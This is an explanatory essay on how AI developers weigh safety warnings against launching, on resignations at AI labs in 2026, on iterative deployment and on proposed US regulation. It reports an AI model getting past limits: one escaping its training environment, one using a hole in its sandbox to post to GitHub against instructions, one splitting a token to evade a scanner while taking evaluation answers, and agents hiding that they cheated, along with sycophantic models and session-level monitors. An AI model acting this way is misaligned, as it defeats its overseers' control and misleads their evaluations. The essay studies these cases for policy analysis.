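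Finally, how decision-makers frame the question affects what they decide. OpenAI described its April 2025 choice as "should we withhold deploying this update" based only on testers' impressions. This framing makes launching the default, so anyone who wants to wait has to prove that something is wrong, often before a test exists that could prove it.

Suppose a two-week delay would do a builder 1 unit of harm and launching a flawed model would do 5. If the delay would let the builder find and fix the flaw, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of a flaw is above 20%. A manager who insists on being 90% sure before delaying will make the wrong choice every time the chance is between 20% and 90%. In the earlier example, the testers' objection raised the chance of a flaw to 50%, which is far from proof but well above the level that justifies a two-week delay.

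Even a warning that everyone accepts can fail if nobody acts on it in time. When an OpenAI research model escaped from its training environment in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down. Someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later, although the company's procedure from August allowed one hour. This account comes from *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, 华尔街见闻's article on the resignation essay of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports.

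### Challenger

The best-known study of an overruled warning is about the space shuttle Challenger. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that on the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in three places held a telephone conference about whether to launch the next morning. The forecast was for 22°F (−5.5°C) overnight, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, worried about how the cold would affect the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster joints. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle exploded 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

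The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a mistake that NASA's ordinary way of working had made likely. After about nine years studying the records, she rejected the usual explanation that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers. She called the process behind the mistake the *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually comes to seem normal.

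In NASA's case this took years. Engineers would find a problem with the O-rings after a flight, work out the cause and fix it. They added a heat-resistant putty as extra protection. The fixes seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When the engineers objected on the eve of Challenger's launch, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe.

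Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster were consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in eight. NASA had also never launched in such cold, so even that limit didn't strictly apply, for the same reason that XiaoIce's record didn't apply to Tay.

Something similar can happen when a builder compares each new model only with the last one. OpenAI later conceded that when it tested its April 2025 update, the version users already had was itself too flattering. If a builder investigates only updates that raise the rate of flattery by 3 percentage points or more, five updates that each raise it by 2 points will all pass, adding 10 points in total. Comparing every update with a fixed standard would prevent this.

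Vaughan also blamed the way knowledge was scattered among groups that kept it to themselves, which is a fair description of Microsoft's Indian trial.

The cases also differ in other ways. NASA had written standards for the seals, and its staff knew the seals did not meet them. OpenAI had no launch standard for flattery, and Microsoft apparently had none for rudeness, so they had little to deviate from, and their failure was closer to never having looked for the problem. AI models also change every few months, which makes past successes even weaker evidence than they were for the shuttle. However, a company can usually withdraw a chatbot after release, while NASA could not call back Challenger after launch.

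Vaughan's most quoted conclusion, drawn from NASA's records, is that the managers were not cynically trading safety for other goals. That may not hold for Facebook and OpenAI either, where documents and employees' accounts show people explicitly weighing engagement when they decided what to launch or fix. Most of them probably believed that engagement was good for users, but what happened at NASA is not a reason to assume so.

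### What got a decision reversed

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update four days after starting its rollout, and Microsoft limited Bing's conversations after ten days. Facebook took more than three years to say that engagement was a bad guide for sensitive subjects.

The difference had little to do with how serious the harm was and more to do with how easy it was to show and fix. A single screenshot could show a chatbot praising a terrible idea or threatening a journalist, but people could see that Polish parties were becoming more negative only by comparing many posts over many months. OpenAI could also quickly return to an older version, and Microsoft could limit the number of turns in a conversation, while whole teams at Facebook had targets tied to the metric that was causing the trouble. OpenAI removed an irritating personality within a week, but it added emotional reliance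 and psychosis to its standard pre-release tests only in October 2025, two months after the Raine family's lawsuit.

Public complaints also shift the burden of proof. Before launch, anyone who wants to wait has to show that there is a problem, but once screenshots spread, anyone who wants to keep the product as it is has to explain them. This evidence may be no better than what the testers had. In April 2025, users reported much the same thing as the testers, but in greater numbers.

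### Did the company change its mind or give in?

A company that changes course after a bad week may have learned something, or it may simply want the bad week to end. Four signs help to distinguish the two:

- **A prediction on record.** If the builder wrote down beforehand what result would change its mind, it can't easily choose a convenient lesson afterwards.
- **A costly change.** A builder that gives up users, revenue or computing power probably believes it has a reason to.
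- **Good timing.** A change made before journalists or lawyers arrive needs some other explanation than pressure from them.
- **Matching private statements.** Memos and testimony should agree with the press release.

None of these tests can settle whether a change of mind is sincere. A lawsuit can force executives to read evidence that persuades them, so a late change may still be sincere. The cost test works only when a builder has become more worried. When OpenAI lowered its estimate of the danger from GPT-2, it could release the model, which most builders want to do anyway. In that case, the best sign of sincerity was that OpenAI kept its old estimate for state-backed groups, which it couldn't observe.

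Here are the four signs in three decisions by OpenAI:

| Sign | Superalignment team, 2023 | Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, 2025 | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on record | Yes | Only in private discussions | Partly, as a safety test |
| Costly change | Promised, apparently not delivered | Yes | Yes |
| Before press or lawsuits | Before lawsuits, amid much press | After public complaints | After much press |
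| Private statements match | No | Partly | Not yet known |

OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people before anyone built it, and publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the work. A 2024 commentary in Lawfare notes that this was a substantial promise from a company whose main expense is computing power. But when Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that year, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Lawfare concluded that the company was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously, but its leaders may instead have believed in the risk all along and still given the computing power to whichever team had a launch coming up. Either way, the pledge was weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because the company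 could make it without giving the team any computing power.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model version that many users seem to have liked. It later trained its models to be less sycophantic, which it could have skipped once press coverage had faded. Together, these decisions are fairly good evidence that the company had changed its view of flattery. Its view of engagement is less clear, because staff received a target for more daily users that autumn.

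The Astra decision required the largest sacrifice. OpenAI had first delayed the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch altogether at the end of September, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI was under intense public pressure at the time, so the timing is not evidence that the test result drove the decision. But a company that only wanted to look careful could have announced a few more weeks of testing, so cancelling the launch suggests that someone with authority believed the result.

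### People moved by what the models could do

Most of the people in these cases changed their minds after seeing how others used a system. The deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed theirs mainly because of what the systems could do.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He could have revised this forecast about future systems without observing any users.

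Bengio changed his position at about the same time. In March 2023 he was one of more than 1,000 experts who signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research, and in May he called the competition between the companies "unhealthy" (Fortune (2023)). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he explains that ChatGPT convinced him the field was much closer than he had assumed to capable systems that nobody knows how to control.

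ChatGPT's launch was a deployment, but the lesson Bengio drew from it was about capability. Much of the evidence had been available earlier, as OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years. Bengio writes that he had "minimized the arguments" of worried colleagues and had believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He wrote this more than three years later, when he was campaigning on the issue, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But he is less likely to have invented an unflattering story, and his public actions in early 2023 fit it.

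Builders can often measure a system's capabilities before launch, which helps them see what it could do if it were misused or had the wrong aims. But capabilities are a poor guide to what people will bother to do. In 2019, GPT-2's ability to write believable news made propaganda look more imminent than it was. Watching users, in turn, doesn't show what they could do with a much better model. For example, the fact that amateurs couldn't hack anything with GPT-2 gave no hint of what they could do with a more capable successor.

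These groups overlap. Lovely notes that Bengio had spent years on the immediate harms of AI and thinks it is a false choice to worry about only those or only extinction. By September 2026 he was also relying on what AI systems had done. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it. The following month he and Hinton joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

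Bengio adds that researchers predicted most of the recent harms years or decades ago. This is true of some, such as sycophancy. The record would be more impressive alongside a list of the predictions that failed, because researchers who predict enough disasters will get some of them right.

### The departures of 2026

At least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February and publicly explained why, according to Tech Brew (2026). Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She was concerned because users had entrusted ChatGPT with an "archive of human candor", and she thought OpenAI was following the same path as Facebook. Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 research on sycophancy, left Anthropic the same week, citing several interconnected crises and constant "pressures to set aside what matters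 most".

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

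Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that he agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger was already publicly worried about Bing Chat in early 2023 and about larger models that might be harder to fix, so his reply was not a change of mind. He and Coxon seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about what an employee should do about it.

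David Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which have so many layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He thought his colleagues were smart and well-meaning, but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down.

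NASA employed many such people and had formal reviews at every level, but it still launched Challenger. Experienced engineers were on the conference call the night before the launch. If Vaughan is right, OpenAI would need to hire such people and also let them stop a launch before they can prove that it's dangerous.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Only the last promise addresses Robinson's complaint, which was about pace and culture rather than a missing safeguard. That depends on OpenAI keeping the promise, though it had shelved Astra that same week.

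Readers of Robinson's essay immediately asked how much people like him give up by speaking out. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This would help in judging sincerity, since someone who is already rich gives up less by leaving, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is correct. It is unclear when Robinson decided to leave. On 10 September he was still advertising for a "safety transparency editor", so he either decided in the last few weeks before he left or recruited for a team he was already thinking of leaving.

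On 8 October Bengio addressed an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, many of whom had trained with him or on his work. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that researchers should leave if they truly prioritised safety. He has an interest in the outcome, which he didn't hide, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff.

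The main argument against following Bengio's advice is that a company is less likely to notice flaws if its worried employees leave. Suppose a company has 20 employees who worry about safety, and each has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw before launch. The chance that at least one notices is about 88%. If 15 of them leave, it falls to 41%. He could answer that failing to notice was seldom the problem. The testers noticed in April 2025, and OpenAI launched anyway. On this view, an employee's warning is more useful outside the company, where it can influence voters and regulators.

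Whether it is right to stay or leave depends on whether the company acts on warnings, and that can change. In July 2026 OpenAI lost Josh Achiam, its chief futurist, and Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety teams, Gizmodo reported. Saachi Jain took over part of Heidecke's job as interim head of safety systems, and two months later Jain explained why OpenAI was holding back Astra. If everyone on those teams had left in July, it's unclear who would have made that case. But an employee whose objections have had no effect for a year has much less reason to stay.

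### People who stayed, or worried less

Almost everything known about these disagreements comes from people who left. Coxon told Time magazine that many of his colleagues were fatalistic. He said they accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control". This may be accurate, but it is one departing employee's account of people who haven't described their own views, and some of them may have thought the danger was smaller than he did.

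People who become less worried have no occasion to announce it. They don't resign, newspapers don't ask them for essays, and if they publish one, readers will suspect them of defending their employer. Suppose that over a year 50 people at a company become more worried and 50 become less so. If ten of the first group resign in public and one of the second writes a blog post, someone following the public record will see ten people becoming more worried for every one becoming less worried, even though the two groups were the same size.

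Worried employees who stay are also hard to hear. On 2 October the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Achiam objected that OpenAI should have explained what kind of information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure the next day. The dismissals may have been justified, but an employee with doubts about the next launch would still think harder before putting those doubts in writing.

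A regular anonymous survey would give a better picture. The companies could ask all their technical staff the same few questions every six months, such as how likely they think a serious accident is in the next year, and publish the distribution of answers. Outsiders could then see how opinion was changing and how far the people who resigned differed from those who stayed.

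## Whether developers must release a system to learn its risks

After a bad launch, builders often say that only real use could have revealed the problem. Microsoft said this about Tay and Bing Chat. OpenAI has turned the idea into a policy called *iterative deployment*, releasing systems early and often to learn from their use.

### The argument for releasing early

The argument has four premises:

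1. Some risks depend on how people behave when they use a system.
2. Nobody can know that behaviour in advance.
3. Early systems are weak enough that their failures do limited harm.
4. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and adapts best by meeting it in small steps.

If all four are true, builders should release each system early and use what they learn to make the next one safer.

In 2022 OpenAI relied mainly on the first two. It had seen unexpected kinds of GPT-3 misuse, and wrote that it had learned from deployment "far more than would have been possible through research alone". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, added the other two. It contrasts two views of how the world will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, builders can learn little about it from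 weaker systems, and the best practice is to treat each one more cautiously than it seems to deserve. If progress is continuous, each system helps builders prepare for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The first premise is clearly true, as Tay's trolls and Poland's political parties showed. The second is true less often than builders suggest. Cheap tests existed for most of the problems, from ELIZA to the AI agents of 2026, although some were small trials with real users.

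The third premise doesn't account for the number of users. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A release to 800 million people would harm about 8,000 of them in the first week. A release to one million would harm about ten, enough for a builder looking for this harm to notice it. The builder would learn much the same thing from the smaller release, with one eight-hundredth of the harm. A small release would miss much rarer harms, and effects like the one in Poland that appear only when everyone has the new system. Apart from these cases, the argument supports small releases much better than large ones.

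Computer security is a good example of the fourth premise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can help people find and fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities. Defenders need that time, but a builder can provide it by giving them access first.

### What OpenAI has meant by it

OpenAI has used the idea that release reveals risks to defend two rather different policies. In 2022 it stressed starting with a small user base and running pilots. But according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Sam Altman and the company had decided it was safest to give many people access to the technology, so that they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws.

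This ambiguity led to an argument about GPT-2. In a 2025 document, OpenAI cited its initial decision to withhold the model as an example of the caution that is appropriate if AI advances in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had helped write its 2019 report on GPT-2 and its 2022 statement. Fortune (2025) reported that he praised most of the new document but objected to this part. According to The Decoder, he argued that GPT-2's gradual release had already followed the iterative approach. He seems to be right, since OpenAI widened access in steps and revised its estimate of the danger along the way.

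In April 2026 Altman was still promising that OpenAI would "learn quickly and course correct", according to TechRadar. OpenAI's latest detailed defence of the policy is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment and submitted them there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

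OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed evaluation suite "can anticipate every behavior".

That is surely true, but the two examples are weaker evidence for deployment than OpenAI suggests. The GitHub submission happened during an internal evaluation, and in the token case the model was trying to take other systems' answers from an evaluation server. Longer tests might have revealed both. The episode also supports only the cautious version of the policy, because the public had no access to the model.

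OpenAI has since asked for more evidence at earlier stages. On 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and its November rules require a review before staff can use a new model. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), an education technology writer, called the piece a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Whether he is right depends on who sets the thresholds and who judges the safeguards.

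### Four objections

**Users bear the risks without having agreed to them.** In September 2026, groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation told Senate leaders that AI companies had repeatedly released "products that endanger users", and asked for more examination of models before deployment (ARI (2026)). Their complaint was about safety, whereas the objection about consent would apply even if the risk were worth taking. Phang and colleagues accepted part of the consent objection when they wrote that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

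OpenAI's best reply is that a release also puts "the benefits of AI into people's hands", so the people who take the risk gain from the product. This reply works well for adults who know they are using something experimental, but much less well for teenagers. It fails for outsiders such as the Philadelphia police, who received a false murder tip from a model they weren't using.

**Some harms cannot be undone**, so a builder may not get the chance to correct a mistake. The groups that wrote to the Senate think advanced AI may threaten humanity's existence, and OpenAI itself includes "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes. OpenAI says it may restrict access as the stakes rise, by limiting a powerful model to trusted users or a controlled environment, or by releasing tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. This is sensible, but by proposing it OpenAI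 concedes that a builder can learn about a system without releasing it to everyone.

Even limited use can have permanent effects. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leaked method was a harmless way to train a small model faster, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

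**Early release speeds up rivals.** OpenAI's 2018 Charter warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Bengio and Coxon think that race is now under way. Altman and Brockman reply that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. In 2022 OpenAI pointed out that customers much preferred models trained to follow users' intentions, so the market sometimes rewards safety research. It admitted that this won't always happen, since more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate, which delays profits. Users also liked the flattering GPT-4o update, so their preferences don't always favor safety.

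A better argument for release is that holding back may achieve little if a rival releases a similar system, as when students at Brown published their own version of GPT-2. This is a serious concern for a company acting alone, but not a reason to oppose a rule that binds every company.

**Lessons from one model may not carry over to a stronger one.** OpenAI concedes this too, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". In an example from its July report, earlier models had given up when they reached the limits of their environment, so watching them had revealed little about one that kept trying. Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that builders should watch the new model itself, in limited use, and that small failures will usually come before large ones. This answer assumes that progress is continuous and that the model will behave the same way with a few monitored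 users as it will later. The second assumption is doubtful if the model can tell when it is being watched.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads.

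To deal with this problem, Collingridge recommended choosing options whose faults will show up quickly and be easy and inexpensive to fix. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve it. His advice supports iterative deployment only if the builder can still reverse course once it has learned something.

After a release, a builder learns more about a system but gradually loses the freedom to act on what it learns. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, but when it removed GPT-4o after more than a year, users' protests made it backtrack. A builder can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Builders therefore need to look for harm soon after launch, ideally with a stopping rule already in place.

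### What drug approval can and can't show

Medicine has long used a compromise between testing drugs before approval and learning from their use. The US Food and Drug Administration generally requires at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a new drug and can require further studies afterward, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains.

In a JAMA study of how often problems emerge after approval, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and safety communications. They found at least one of these for 71 products (32%), and the first typically came about four years after approval. Only three products were withdrawn. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier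 study that estimated a 20% chance that a drug would acquire a new boxed warning or leave the market over 25 years.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) that the FDA gave accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 had later safety actions. Comparing this with the 32% in Downing and colleagues' study doesn't show that faster approval is linked to more safety problems, because most of the actions were ordinary warnings, which that study did not count. Without those warnings, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a safety action. Other studies do link faster approval to more safety problems later.

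Downing's result is good evidence that testing before launch will never make monitoring unnecessary. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. But the result doesn't support skipping the trials, because it covers only drugs that the FDA approved, and most drugs that enter human trials are never approved. The 32% also can't be used to estimate how often AI systems will turn out to have problems.

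The comparison with drug trials has other limits. A company may replace a chatbot before a four-year study of it could finish, whereas a pill stays the same for decades. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly for particular conditions, but people use one chatbot for programming, homework and grief. Drug trials measure the health of volunteers, while A/B tests have mostly measured whether users come back the next day, and those users may not know they are in a test.

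In some ways AI companies have an easier job than drug regulators. They can withdraw a chatbot everywhere within a day or so. They can also search conversations for signs of harm, while drug regulators depend heavily on doctors and patients to report it, so an AI company would have little excuse for taking four years to notice a serious problem.

### The rules proposed in late 2026

In December 2026 the United States had no federal law requiring companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported in June. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

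Three bills would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

| Bill | Who would test | What a developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | A model that meets government safety standards, tested before staff or the public use it |
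| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which called for model cards (public summaries of a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Most of that evidence shows more about whether a company has a sound process than about whether a particular model is safe.

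Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. His bill would reverse the default OpenAI used in April 2025, which favoured launching. Under a licensing system, the developer must justify launching, and a regulator that remains unsure can refuse.

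The SAFE AI Act would apply earliest, because it covers use by a company's own staff. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This partly answers the objection about consent, since outsiders who never agreed to the risk could recover their losses. But if staff can't use a model until it passes, the developer can't offer evidence from staff use. The regulator could solve this by approving a few monitored users first and reviewing the results before allowing more. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said that companies should show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which leaves room for small trials.

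According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were also working on a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would override state AI laws, while the three later bills would leave stronger state laws in place. OpenAI supports giving public institutions the means to evaluate models before deployment.

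Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Developers will have replaced their current models by then. This Congress also ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills. In the meantime, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

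Regulators would also have to decide which harms to test for. Representative Sara Jacobs, another sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, mentions threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. The July version of the FRONTIER Act called for assessments of catastrophic risk. The groups that wrote to the Senate treated chatbot safety for children as a separate measure, beyond their minimum demands. A regulator that tested only for catastrophic dangers would probably have approved the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's safety tests had the same gap.
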